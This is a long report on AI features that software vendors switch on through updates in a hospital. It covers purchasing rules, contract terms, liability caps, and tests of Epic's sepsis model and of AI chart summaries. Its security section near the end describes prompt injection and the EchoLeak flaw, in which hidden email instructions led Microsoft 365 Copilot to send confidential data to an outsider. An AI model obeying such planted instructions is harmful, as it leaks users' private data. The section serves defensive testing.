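| M-25-22, on buying AI | From the next renewal or extension | From the next renewal or extension | From the next renewal or extension |
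| OMB's rules on language models | The hospital must ask about the model when it next orders the software | Not a language model | Not a language model |
| GSA's clause | Applies if the hospital's contract includes it | Not a language model | Not a language model |

The hospital should therefore have tested the sepsis score and completed an impact assessment before the score reached nurses. Because the vendor switched it on overnight, the hospital broke this rule without knowing it. Once someone notices, the hospital has to stop using the score until it has completed the testing and assessment, unless its department's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

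The hospital could argue that ward managers only glance at the staff ranking (C) and make up their own minds. The rota would help to check this, because managers who nearly always choose the top-ranked person are using the ranking as a principal basis for their decisions, even if they say otherwise. Doctors who read the chart summary (A) and rarely open the notes beneath it are using the summary in the same way.

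EU procurement law covers contracts "for pecuniary interest", broadly those in which the public body gives something of value in return. A free update seems to fall outside that description. A rival company could still object that the update changed the existing contract so much that the hospital should have held a new tender. Under Article 72 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive, a change can require a new tender if it considerably extends the contract's scope or would have attracted other bidders had it been part of the original tender. Companies that specialise in sepsis scores could say they would have bid.

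A court might accept this for the sepsis score, though probably not for a small improvement to a search box. But the rule exists to give competitors a fair chance, and a patient or nurse would struggle to use it. Even if a rival won its case, the new tender would lead to a test of the score only if the hospital required one.

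## Contract terms for features added after signature

When a free update falls outside the purchasing rules, the customer has to rely on its existing contract. The hospital's contract is three years old and doesn't mention AI, so the vendor's right to add the three features and its promises about them depend on standard clauses written for ordinary software.

### How an old contract admits a new feature

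Contracts for online software usually let the vendor change the service. This suits both sides, because neither wants to sign an amendment for every repair. But the clause that lets a vendor speed up a search box may also let it add a score that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Although many vendors promise not to reduce the product's functions significantly, that promise doesn't stop them from adding features the customer doesn't want.

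The contract may also incorporate the current version of terms on the vendor's website, which lets the vendor change part of the contract by editing a web page. Other vendors publish separate AI terms that a customer accepts by using the feature. If the feature is on by default, the first use may be a nurse opening a patient's record. The hospital could argue that a nurse has no authority to change its contract, especially if the contract requires signed amendments. That argument is weaker if the contract also lets the vendor update its online terms.

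Old contract wording can also take on a new meaning, as the law firm Shumaker explains in *When Your SaaS Vendor Becomes an AI Company Overnight*. A clause that lets the vendor use customers' data to "improve services" may once have meant fixing bugs, but may now allow it to train models. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, warned that quietly changing terms to allow such training could be unfair or deceptive. The warning is about data, so it would not help a hospital complaining that nobody has tested the score.

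### What standard terms promise

*Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the usual arrangement. The customer pays for access and is responsible for how it uses the tool, while the vendor maintains the model and caps its own liability. Standard AI agreements often disclaim any warranty that the output is accurate or fit for a purpose. Morgan Lewis considers this arrangement reasonable for tools that left every consequential decision to a person. It is harder to defend for the sepsis score (B), because the vendor chose the alert level and turned on the alerts.

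Terms on permitted use can shift more of the risk to the customer. A vendor may forbid customers to rely on AI output for medical decisions, or pass on such a ban from the company that developed the model. Even if the ban does not keep the feature out of the EU's high-risk category, the vendor could still argue in a dispute over money that the hospital broke the contract when its doctors relied on the chart summary (A).

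Vendors are more willing to offer an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost of certain claims, for copyright than for wrong answers. A copyright indemnity would help if an AI summary reproduced someone's textbook, but not if it left out a patient's allergy.

Free features may come with even weaker promises, depending on why they are free. Vendors commonly supply previews and trials "as is", without the paid product's warranties or service commitments. A finished feature included in a paid subscription may get the same promises as the rest of the subscription. Because the hospital pays nothing extra for any of these, it should check whether the contract classes each feature as a preview, a trial or part of the subscription.

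The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that more buyers now obtain accuracy thresholds, performance benchmarks and a commitment from the vendor to correct poor results. Vendors are agreeing to these terms mainly where AI performs critical tasks, and the firm's clients are probably larger than the average customer. Customers who received an AI feature through an update had no negotiation in which to request these terms.

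### Terms to ask for

The table lists eight terms a customer could seek, each with the vendor's likely objection and a compromise both might accept.

| Term | What it achieves | Why a vendor resists | A realistic compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before activation | Time to name an owner and arrange a test | It may release changes every week | 30 days' written notice, only for features that score, rank or advise on people |
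| Off until accepted | The customer decides before anyone relies on the feature | Fewer customers will use it | Off by default for those same features, with security repairs exempt |
| Refusal without losing the main product | A refusal the customer can afford | It must maintain the product with and without the feature | A switch that stops the processing, or exit with a refund where no switch is possible |
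| Test evidence | A basis for deciding whether to test further | Competitors might see the results | A confidential summary and a trial on the customer's own data |
| Notice of model changes | A chance to retest | The model developer may give it little warning | Notice as soon as the vendor knows, and a delay while the old version is available |
| Incident reporting | Warning of faults found at other customers | A report could be used against it in court | Prompt reports of confirmed serious faults, without admitting liability |
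| Logs and audit | A record of what staff saw, and a check on the vendor's claims | Storage costs and other customers' confidentiality | Export of the customer's own logs, an independent yearly report, and a full audit after a serious incident |
| Indemnity | Money when someone else claims against the customer | It can't control how staff use the output | Cover for faults the vendor controls, up to a separate, higher cap |

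Some public bodies already have versions of these terms. Under the California Department of General Services' *Generative AI ITGP*, a set of contract provisions, a contractor must notify the state in writing if it supplies generative AI that it has not previously reported, which can apply to a feature added years after signature. The department's *2025 Summary of GenAI Changes* explains that the state has since dropped its separate reporting form and moved its generative AI language into its general terms. The general terms are a sensible place for it because a buyer may not realise that a purchase involves AI. However, the clause covers only generative AI, as do the state's purchasing guidelines.

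If a contract requires a vendor to report AI that it "provides", the vendor could comply by giving notice on the day it switches the feature on. California Courts' *GenAI Contract Provisions* instead require notice as soon as the contractor intends to include generative AI, which could give a court time to object.

Shumaker recommends advance notice of any material change, with time to evaluate it and a right to terminate. For software that is hard to replace, such as a patient records system, a right to refuse just the new feature is more useful than a right to terminate.

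According to Law Insider, a database of contract wording, ten state contracts contain a stricter clause that bars the seller from using products or services that rely on AI without the state's written authorisation. The examples it names have the same title, so they may all come from one template. A county clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Generative AI Clause in Contracts* lets the county refuse generative AI that a contractor discloses, or end the contract at once and pay only for what it has received. These clauses show that some suppliers accept such terms, but they don't show whether anyone enforces them.

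For terms on model updates, a customer can start with the *AI Self Reporting Addendum* from GovRAMP, which assesses cloud products for state and local governments. The addendum asks vendors whether administrators can delay a model update, return to an earlier version and see when staff have used AI. The customer should put any yes answer in the contract, because a questionnaire alone may not bind the vendor. The chart summary's vendor can keep an old version of the model only while the model's developer still offers it. For a high-risk system in the EU, Article 25 requires a written agreement between the vendor and the developer, which should at least give the vendor the information it needs.

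The contract may also become outdated. National Law Review recommends including a way to revise it after major model changes or when the customer expands its use of the AI. This would help if the hospital began using the sepsis score in its emergency department, where the vendor's original promises might not apply.

### A cap on a free feature

A vendor that breaks its promises may still owe very little, because most software contracts cap damages. A common cap is the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For a free feature, the size of that cap depends on which fees count toward it.

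In this invented calculation, the hospital pays €600,000 a year for its records and rota software and nothing for the sepsis score. An update makes the score miss some patients. The hospital loses €5 million in compensation, legal costs and case reviews. The calculation assumes the vendor broke the contract, the contract excludes none of these losses, and no law overrides the cap.

| How the contract sets the cap | Most the vendor pays | Left with the hospital |
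|---|---|---|
| 12 months of fees under the whole contract | €600,000 | €4.4 million |
| 12 months of fees for the feature that caused the loss | €0 | €5 million |
| A separate cap of five times the yearly contract fees | €3 million | €2 million |

Under the second wording, charging a small price for the score would let the customer recover very little of the loss. If the score cost €20,000 a year, the vendor would pay at most €20,000, or 0.4% of the loss.

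A court might refuse to read a liability cap as zero, since the hospital could then recover no damages if the vendor broke its promises about the feature. The hospital could also argue that it paid for the score as part of a package. Some vendors avoid the dispute by capping liability for free products at a small fixed sum. A better solution for the customer is a sentence stating that, for any feature without its own price, "fees" means all fees under the contract.

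With that sentence alone, the hospital would still bear 88% of the loss, so it should also ask for the third wording, which lawyers call a supercap. It should check whether the cap also limits the indemnity, and whether it applies to each claim or to all claims together, because an earlier data breach might already have used up a combined cap.

Vendors have a serious reason for capping their liability. If this vendor had 100 similar customers and the same faulty update cost each of them €5 million, it would face claims of €500 million against yearly revenue of €60 million. Unlimited liability could bankrupt it and leave most of the hospitals unpaid. That risk justifies capping the vendor's liability, but not excluding it entirely. The vendor also increased the danger by switching the score on everywhere at once instead of starting with a few hospitals.

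A high liability cap protects the customer only up to the amount the vendor can pay. At the conference panel IPWatchdog reported on, Stephanie Curcio said that many AI companies still find insurance hard to obtain because insurers do not understand the risks well. A customer that negotiates a supercap should therefore ask for proof of insurance that covers the AI feature. The cap does not bind injured patients, who can still bring claims against the hospital or the vendor.

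### Which templates reach later features

Several organisations have published AI terms that customers can copy. Their usefulness for bundled features depends largely on how they define what they cover.

The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José founded in November 2023, offers two of the best-known American templates. Its *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a set of 23 questions, asks the vendor to list each function separately and describe the default settings, the information the hospital needed before the update. Its Vendor Agreement is an addendum to a purchase contract. According to the coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), the agreement contains ten provisions on matters including performance, bias, incident response and auditing, and requires the vendor to keep its FactSheet current.

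The guide tells officials to attach the Vendor Agreement to purchases that involve an AI system. The hospital's contract did not involve one, so an official following the guide would have left the Vendor Agreement out. If a contract does include it, the vendor must update the FactSheet, which should reveal any new function of the same system. It is less clear whether an update would reveal a separate system the vendor adds, because the GovAI Coalition asks vendors for one FactSheet per system. A city could close this gap by attaching the Vendor Agreement to all its software contracts.

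Even an up-to-date FactSheet may contain little evidence. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies. Twenty-one of the FactSheets reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure of performance without giving a number. One vendor that did give a figure claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". Vendors were much better at describing what their products were for than how well they performed.

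Some vendors treated the FactSheet as marketing, but others left things out for understandable reasons. They expected competitors to obtain their answers through public-records requests, or they used another company's model and often did not know how its developer had trained it. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation with the vendor, then adding independent audits, pilots or tests. The researchers worked closely with the Coalition, which makes their criticism of its template more persuasive. Their findings are about voluntary, public documents, so a confidential report required by contract might contain more.

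The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) demand more of the supplier. The supplier must test the system before delivery and, if the buyer asks, do so in the buyer's own environment. A hospital could use this clause to have the system validated locally. The supplier must also keep the logs it controls for the whole contract, while the Act requires at least six months. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year or after a substantial modification.

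These clauses cover the AI systems that the buyer lists in an annex, "including any new versions thereof". If the original sepsis score was on the list, a retrained version would be covered, and the supplier would have to assess it again if the change was a substantial modification. A separate score that the vendor added later would not be on the list. The right to a test in the buyer's environment applies before delivery, so a careful buyer would extend it to later versions.

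A hospital might be able to make the clauses cover features added later by listing its whole record system in the annex, which allows a buyer to list an algorithmic system that the AI Act would not count as AI. Adding a sepsis score in an update would then arguably change the listed system's purpose and require a new assessment. This drafting is untested, and a vendor would object to applying high-risk terms to an ordinary database. For most hospitals, a short clause on new AI features would be easier to negotiate.

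The European Commission also publishes a light version for AI that is not high-risk. According to Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map*, this version is voluntary and meant for systems that could still endanger people's health, safety or rights. It would suit the chart summary.

The high-risk clauses require the supplier to indemnify the buyer for infringements of intellectual property, data protection and "equivalent rights", but they do not settle who pays for a missed case of sepsis, and they set no cap on liability. The rest of the contract has to deal with both. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells complains that the official commentary gives little help with fitting the clauses into the rest of the contract. A buyer could attach all the safety clauses to a contract that caps damages at the price of the feature.

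Two American contracts deal with later features more directly. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms* (2026) of WMATA, Washington's transit authority, require the contractor to list the AI in its products on each order and warrant that they contain no other AI. The contractor must also test any AI before making it available. This testing duty would apply to a later update even if the warranty described the product only on the day of the order, as a contractor might argue.

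The City of Everett's *AI Supplemental Terms* with its supplier Govstream have the clearest scope. They cover any feature or component of the service that uses AI, without listing features or referring to a date. Govstream must immediately stop using an AI feature if the city asks. If the city finds that a feature breaks the requirements, Govstream has 30 days to fix it, for example by replacing it with something that doesn't use AI. Govstream must also investigate suspected incidents, including near misses, on request. Under these terms, the hospital could have had the sepsis score switched off on the first morning, but only after somebody had noticed it, so the terms would work best together with a duty to give notice.

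The two contracts also differ on indemnity. Everett's supplier must cover third-party claims arising from anything it does or fails to do in providing the AI. WMATA's contractor must cover only claims that result from breaking the AI terms, so WMATA would first have to show a breach, such as inadequate testing. A vendor is more likely to agree to WMATA's version, which still gives it a reason to test.

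Templates for bundled AI are less developed elsewhere. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) reported in July that Australia's model clauses required sellers to get the government's approval before using AI to provide their services, but that the clauses for buying software with AI in it were still to come.

### Who can negotiate these terms

A customer can propose an addendum at any time during a contract. Business Law Today (2024) published one that favours the buyer and is designed to attach to an existing agreement. But the vendor also has to sign it, and has little reason to do so mid-contract.

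Small customers often accept standard terms even when they first sign. A lawyer's fee for negotiating them may exceed the price of the software, and the vendor can do without one clinic's business. Vendors can also fairly object that a company with a thousand customers can't run a thousand different update procedures.

Joint purchasing partly answers that objection. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) argues that technology companies do not want to build different products for Los Angeles and San Francisco, and that state and local governments are too large a market to ignore, so both sides benefit from common terms. Doty worked for San José and so had an interest in the Coalition's success, but the argument is plausible, because a vendor has to build a switch only once if hundreds of agencies ask for the same one.

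The GovAI Coalition (2025) had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025, and members had submitted over 100 contracts that others could join. But most of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the Coalition terms that mattered most to them. This is reasonable for each city, but it weakens the group, because a vendor that receives different terms from every customer is again negotiating with each one separately.

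Agencies that join a shared contract also inherit its flaws, such as a missing clause on features added later. The agency that negotiates first should therefore bring in a clinician or other specialist as well as a lawyer, and include a clause on new AI features even if the product has none yet. A group can then obtain notice, an off switch and a higher cap for all its members.

Renewal is the best opportunity to add these terms to an existing contract. FAS proposes that American states make vendor fact sheets a condition of both the original award and renewal. The hospital can act sooner if the vendor wants something from it, such as an order for another module or permission to name the hospital in its advertising. The hospital could agree on condition that the vendor switches off the sepsis score and the staff ranking (C) until their owners approve them, and signs a clause covering any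 features it adds later.

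## Testing a bundled feature before use and after updates

If the vendor agrees to switch the three features off until their owners approve them, the owners will need evidence that each feature works at their hospital. No single party can produce all of that evidence. Only the model developer or the vendor can examine the training data, look inside the model and compare its versions on the same records. The vendor can do all of this for the sepsis score (B), but for the chart summary (A) the vendor depends on what the language model's developer will share.

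Only the hospital can find out how often its wards take temperatures, which of its patients turned out to have sepsis, and what nurses do when an alert appears. That response can matter as much as the model's accuracy. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a widely used sepsis score in 2023.

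### The first outside test of a bundled sepsis score

Epic includes the Epic Sepsis Model in its patient-record software. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it.

That year Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, a level within the range Epic suggested. The score reached that level in 6,971 stays, but it missed 1,709 of the stays with sepsis. A ward can work out the two results it most needs from these figures:

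- Sepsis cases caught: 2,552 − 1,709 = 843, and 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33%.
- Alerts that were correct: 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%.

The other 6,128 alerts were false alarms, about seven for every correct one.

Epic's sepsis prediction model did worse when Michigan researchers tested it than Epic had reported. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* compares the results using the "area under the curve", the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's documents and studies with its customers gave 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

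Epic replied that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the score. It also said their alert level was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher level would cause fewer false alarms, but it would also catch even fewer than a third of the cases. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also argued the score would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so alerts could have helped them. But staff would have had to check 6,971 patients to find them, or about 38 for each one.

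Part of the disagreement was over how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise.

The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later study in which the software could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

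### Tests of the newer version

Epic has since released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. In *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* (Becker's Hospital Review), the company said hospitals using an updated model had seen more timely alerts and fewer false positives. Three large outside tests of the second version appeared in 2026.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had each adjusted Epic's model to their own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covered 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, which had also trained the model locally. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical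 Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the model without local adjustment on 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area, using the alert level that Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

| Test | Version and setting | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan researchers, 2021 | First version, one health system | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | Second version, adjusted locally, four health systems | 60%, fixed by the researchers | 13% to 26% |
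| Dutta and colleagues | Second version, trained locally, nine hospitals | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second version, not adjusted, three hospitals | 62% | 14.5% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the researchers used different alert levels and patients. But the second version is clearly better than the first. It did better on every measure at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. It also depends less on doctors' suspicions. Dutta and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when they counted only scores from before treatment. The same restriction had reduced the first version's area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

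Most alerts are still wrong, and some patients never get a usable score. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if the blood count is not back yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that period, and Wong and colleagues excluded those cases. Catching 60% of the remaining cases therefore means catching only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

It is also uncertain whether the score saves lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that the Epic model might. After a hospital introduced alerts, patients' odds of dying there from sepsis fell by 44%. However, the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment does not improve.

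### Who should carry the main burden

Vendors can test a model once for all their customers, and they have data and statisticians that a small hospital lacks. In an editorial on the 2021 study, quoted by Fierce Healthcare, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente wanted health systems to support data scientists who could evaluate such models. But they expected local testing to become very difficult as models grew more complex, which would place more responsibility on developers.

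A vendor's results may not hold elsewhere. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several health conditions.

The tests of the second version suggest that the vendor could measure how well the model ranks patients, while each hospital sets its own alert level. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92, so the vendor's figure was a fair guide to ranking. The right alert level varied much more. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert level of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would have missed more patients at Emory's level, and Emory would have had more false alarms at Michigan's.

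The vendor should therefore do most of this work, by showing that the model works at several kinds of hospital and giving customers the tools to test it themselves. Each hospital should then choose an alert level and check it on its own patients, a step that many American hospitals skip. This check is another reason for vendors to supply such a score switched off.

### Testing before use

The hospital's part of the work has seven steps:

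1. Define the use. The owner writes down who will see the output, for which patients, and what they should do about it. "Warn the ward nurse about adult inpatients who may develop sepsis within hours" is specific enough to test, but "support sepsis care" is not.
2. Choose the harm that matters most. For the sepsis score, this is a missed patient, followed by too many false alarms.
3. Run the feature silently. The software calculates and stores its scores, but staff do not see them and care for patients as usual. Mass General Brigham did this for more than five months before considering whether to use the score.
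4. Compare the scores with a reference, which is an independent record of which patients had the condition and when. Scores from after doctors began treatment should not count as warnings.
5. Check subgroups, such as age groups, ethnic groups and individual wards.
6. Set a stopping rule before anyone sees the results. It says which results would end the trial and which would lead the hospital to switch the feature off after launch.
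7. Switch the feature on in one or two wards, watch how staff respond, and extend it if the results hold.

The definition used to judge whether alerts are correct can change the test result considerably. Dutta and colleagues found that 11% of alerts were correct under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, but only about 6% were under a definition designed for public-health monitoring. A hospital's doctors should choose a definition before the test, even if the medical debate over definitions remains unsettled. They should also read a sample of records to check that the computer applies the definition properly, as the Mass General Brigham team did with 35 records.

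The hospital also has to decide what counts as one alert. Tuttle and colleagues got their figure of 14.5% by counting each hospital stay once. When they checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction during the stay, only 4% of the positive predictions were correct, or 24 false alarms for every true one. This is closer to what a nurse would experience. Muting further alerts for eight hours after the first one made the predictions less accurate, probably because an early false alarm could silence a later correct one. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should include the muting in its test.

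Subgroup checks also need to measure the share of cases caught at the alert level. In the same study, the score caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34, even though its area under the curve was higher for the younger group (0.87 versus 0.75). The model ranked young patients well, but most of those with sepsis never reached the alert level. A hospital that compared age groups only by area under the curve would have missed this. The younger group had only 54 cases, so the true share caught could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

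Small hospitals will often have too few cases for a quick answer. A hospital with 10,000 stays a year, 3% of them involving sepsis, sees about 25 cases a month. If the score catches 15 of the 25, or 60%, the true share could plausibly be from 41% to 77%. After four months and 100 cases, the same 60% rate would narrow the range to between 50% and 69%. Hospitals with similar patients could narrow the range sooner by pooling their results.

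There is no official threshold for when a hospital should stop using the score. A hospital might adopt the score only if it catches at least half of all cases with no more than six false alarms for each correct alert. After launch, the hospital might switch it off if nurses ignore most of the alerts for a month.

The staff ranking (C) needs a different test because there is no reliable record of who was most suitable for a shift or promotion. Past promotions are a poor reference because they may contain the bias the hospital is looking for. The hospital could instead copy a nurse's record into a test system, change only her sick leave and see whether her rank changes. If it does, the personnel manager has to decide whether the hospital can justify letting sick leave affect the ranking.

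### When the vendor offers no silent mode or fixed version

Some vendors only let customers switch a feature on or off. In that case, the hospital can ask for a test copy of the software, or ask the vendor to run the model on last year's stays and return the scores. Tests on past records can make a model look too good if they include information that staff did not have at the time. For example, the record may list a laboratory result at the time the blood was drawn, although the result came back two hours later.

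If neither option is available, the hospital could turn the score on in a single ward that continues its usual sepsis checks. This gives weaker evidence because the alerts change what staff do. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and under the definition Wong and colleagues used, those orders help determine whether a patient counts as having sepsis. The alert can then appear correct because of the orders it prompted. The four health systems in their study had to accept this risk because they already depended on sepsis alerts and could not turn them off for a silent test. The researchers found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the new version started, which makes a large distortion less likely.

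Testing also takes time, and the vendor may change the model before the hospital has finished. If the vendor won't keep a version fixed, the hospital can ask it to record the version number with each output. The hospital can also run the same test cases every week, and if their sepsis scores change, the model has changed. A language model may word a chart summary differently each time even without an update, so the hospital should check whether the important facts are there.

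These workarounds are good enough for a feature that drafts letters. But a hospital should keep the sepsis score turned off if it can't get a silent run, a test copy or results on past records. A trial on a live ward is defensible only if the vendor has good evidence from similar hospitals.

### How many summaries to check

A hospital can test a sepsis score by comparing it with what happened to the patient, but someone has to test a summary of the patient's notes by reading the notes and looking for what the summary left out.

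In August and September 2024, UC San Diego Health had ten doctors try Epic's built-in summary tool on recent patient records in a test system before introducing it. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analysed the doctors' written comments on 147 summaries. They found 71 positive remarks, 46 reports of missing information and five of invented or incorrect information. One summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although it was in the notes the tool had read. Another gave the wrong severity for a patient's heart-valve disease.

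The doctors chose what to comment on and may have overlooked other omissions, so these figures are not error rates. Epic also required them to rate each summary as positive or negative. A hospital that relied on these ratings would have missed the problems that doctors mentioned only in comments on summaries they had rated positive. The tool used a March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which could read only a few notes at once. Models have improved greatly since then, so a current tool may leave out less, but a hospital still has to test the version it has.

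A 2025 trial at Stanford Health Care used a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to draft the summaries doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that doctors used the AI's text in 57% of 384 discharges and gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries. According to a table in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, 25 of the 100 left something out, two contained invented information, and one could have caused moderate harm. Stanford University (2026) describes the summaries as safe, which is fair for drafts that doctors check before signing, but nobody checks the hospital's chart summary before a doctor reads it.

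One harmful summary in 100 is also weak evidence about the true rate, which could plausibly be as high as 5%. To see how many summaries a hospital needs to check, suppose that 1% contain a serious error. Each summary then has a 99% chance of containing none, and the chance that *n* summaries all contain none is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, this has to be no more than 5%:

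0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 299

The hospital therefore has to check about 300 summaries. If it checked only 100, it would have a 37% chance of finding no serious errors. Dividing three by the error rate gives the approximate sample size needed, so detecting an error that occurs in one summary in 1,000 requires a sample of about 3,000.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the hospital needs to review about 600 summaries. Reviewing even 300 would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. But at an error rate of 1%, doctors who open 500 charts a day would encounter five serious errors daily, and the real rate may be higher. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* cites a pilot of AI-drafted visit notes in which 5.3% of 356 notes contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

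Published error rates can look lower when they count sentences rather than whole summaries. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study that found invented content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. If such errors occurred independently, about 14% of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

A hospital with little time can choose charts where an omission would be dangerous, such as those of patients who have severe allergies or take blood thinners, and check only whether the AI summary includes those facts. This takes about a minute per chart. It does not give an overall error rate, but it tests for the omissions the hospital is most worried about.

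The hospital should also test how doctors use the summaries. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that trainee doctors edited less of the AI's summaries than of those written by doctors, even though senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI's. Polished text may have made the trainees less careful. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a 90-day trial, run before the tool goes to everyone, that randomly assigns 284 doctors to use Epic's summaries or work as usual. Few hospitals could run a trial that large, but most could start with one department.

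### Retesting after an update

A test result applies only to the version and conditions the hospital tested. Suppose the vendor retrains the model behind its sepsis score, and patients who used to score 14 now score 9. The new model may rank patients better, but a hospital that leaves its alert level at 14 would miss those patients, and nothing on the nurse's screen would look different.

Conditions can also change while a model stays the same. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that Epic's sepsis alerts jumped when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

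Repeating every test after every update would be impossible, so the amount of retesting should depend on what changed.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Layout or wording on the screen | Check that staff still see the output and understand it |
| Alert level or muting rule | Recalculate missed cases and false alarms from stored scores |
| Model, training data or the instructions given to a language model | A new silent run or a new sample of summaries, with both versions on the same cases if possible |
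| The hospital's own data, such as a new laboratory system | Check the inputs, then recent results |
| Patients, such as a new ward or an epidemic | Check results for the patients affected |
| Purpose or users | Start again from the first step |
| Access to more data, or new powers to act | Security tests |
| Something the vendor won't describe | Treat the feature as a new model |

If the vendor has tested the new version under an FDA-authorised change control plan, the hospital can do a shorter test, but it still needs to check its own alert level.

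The hospital should also check recent results regularly even when it knows of no change, because the vendor may not have announced one. This takes little work once the software stores its scores. Dutta and colleagues calculated the model's accuracy for every week of their study and found no decline. A small hospital would have too few cases to do this weekly, but it could calculate accuracy every few months.

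### Security tests

An assistant that can read emails and files also needs security tests, because an accurate assistant can still reveal confidential information. One danger is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document and the assistant follows them as if the user had written them.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published details of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could read the email and send confidential data to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

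Customers could not have repaired this flaw themselves, so the vendor has to do the specialist testing and fix what it finds. But a customer can run simple tests with invented data. It can create a fake confidential file, sign in as someone who should not have access to it, and ask the assistant about the file's contents. It can also put a harmless hidden instruction in a test document, such as a request to end every answer with a certain word, and see whether the assistant follows it. The hospital should also try the hidden-instruction test on the chart summary, because patients' records include letters from outside the hospital.

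Passing these tests shows only that those attempts failed, and attackers will try others. The hospital can limit the damage by giving the assistant access to as few records as possible and requiring a person's approval before it sends anything outside the hospital.

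## When a bundled feature causes harm: who pays and who reports

Even a well-tested sepsis score misses some patients. Suppose a 71-year-old man is recovering from a hip operation at the hospital. He develops a fever in the evening, but his ward takes temperatures only twice a day, so the sepsis score (B) keeps using that morning's normal reading and stays below the alert level all night. Before the update, night nurses filled in a paper chart every four hours to look for signs of sepsis, but they have stopped because they now expect the score to alert them. By morning the patient is in septic shock, and he survives with permanent kidney damage.

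The table shows whom he could sue and what he would usually have to prove.

| Possible defendant | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | A defect, an injury and a causal link between them | A defective design, an inadequate warning or carelessness, and that it caused the injury |
| Developer of a model inside the feature | The same, and that the model made the product defective | Similar, if the court treats the model as part of a product |
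| Reseller | That it failed to name its supplier or a liable company in the EU within a month | Varies by state |
| Hospital | Usually carelessness, under national law | Carelessness |
| Nurse or doctor | Care below the professional standard | Care below the professional standard |

The vendor built the sepsis model itself, so this patient has no separate model developer to sue.

### Which updates the new EU rules cover

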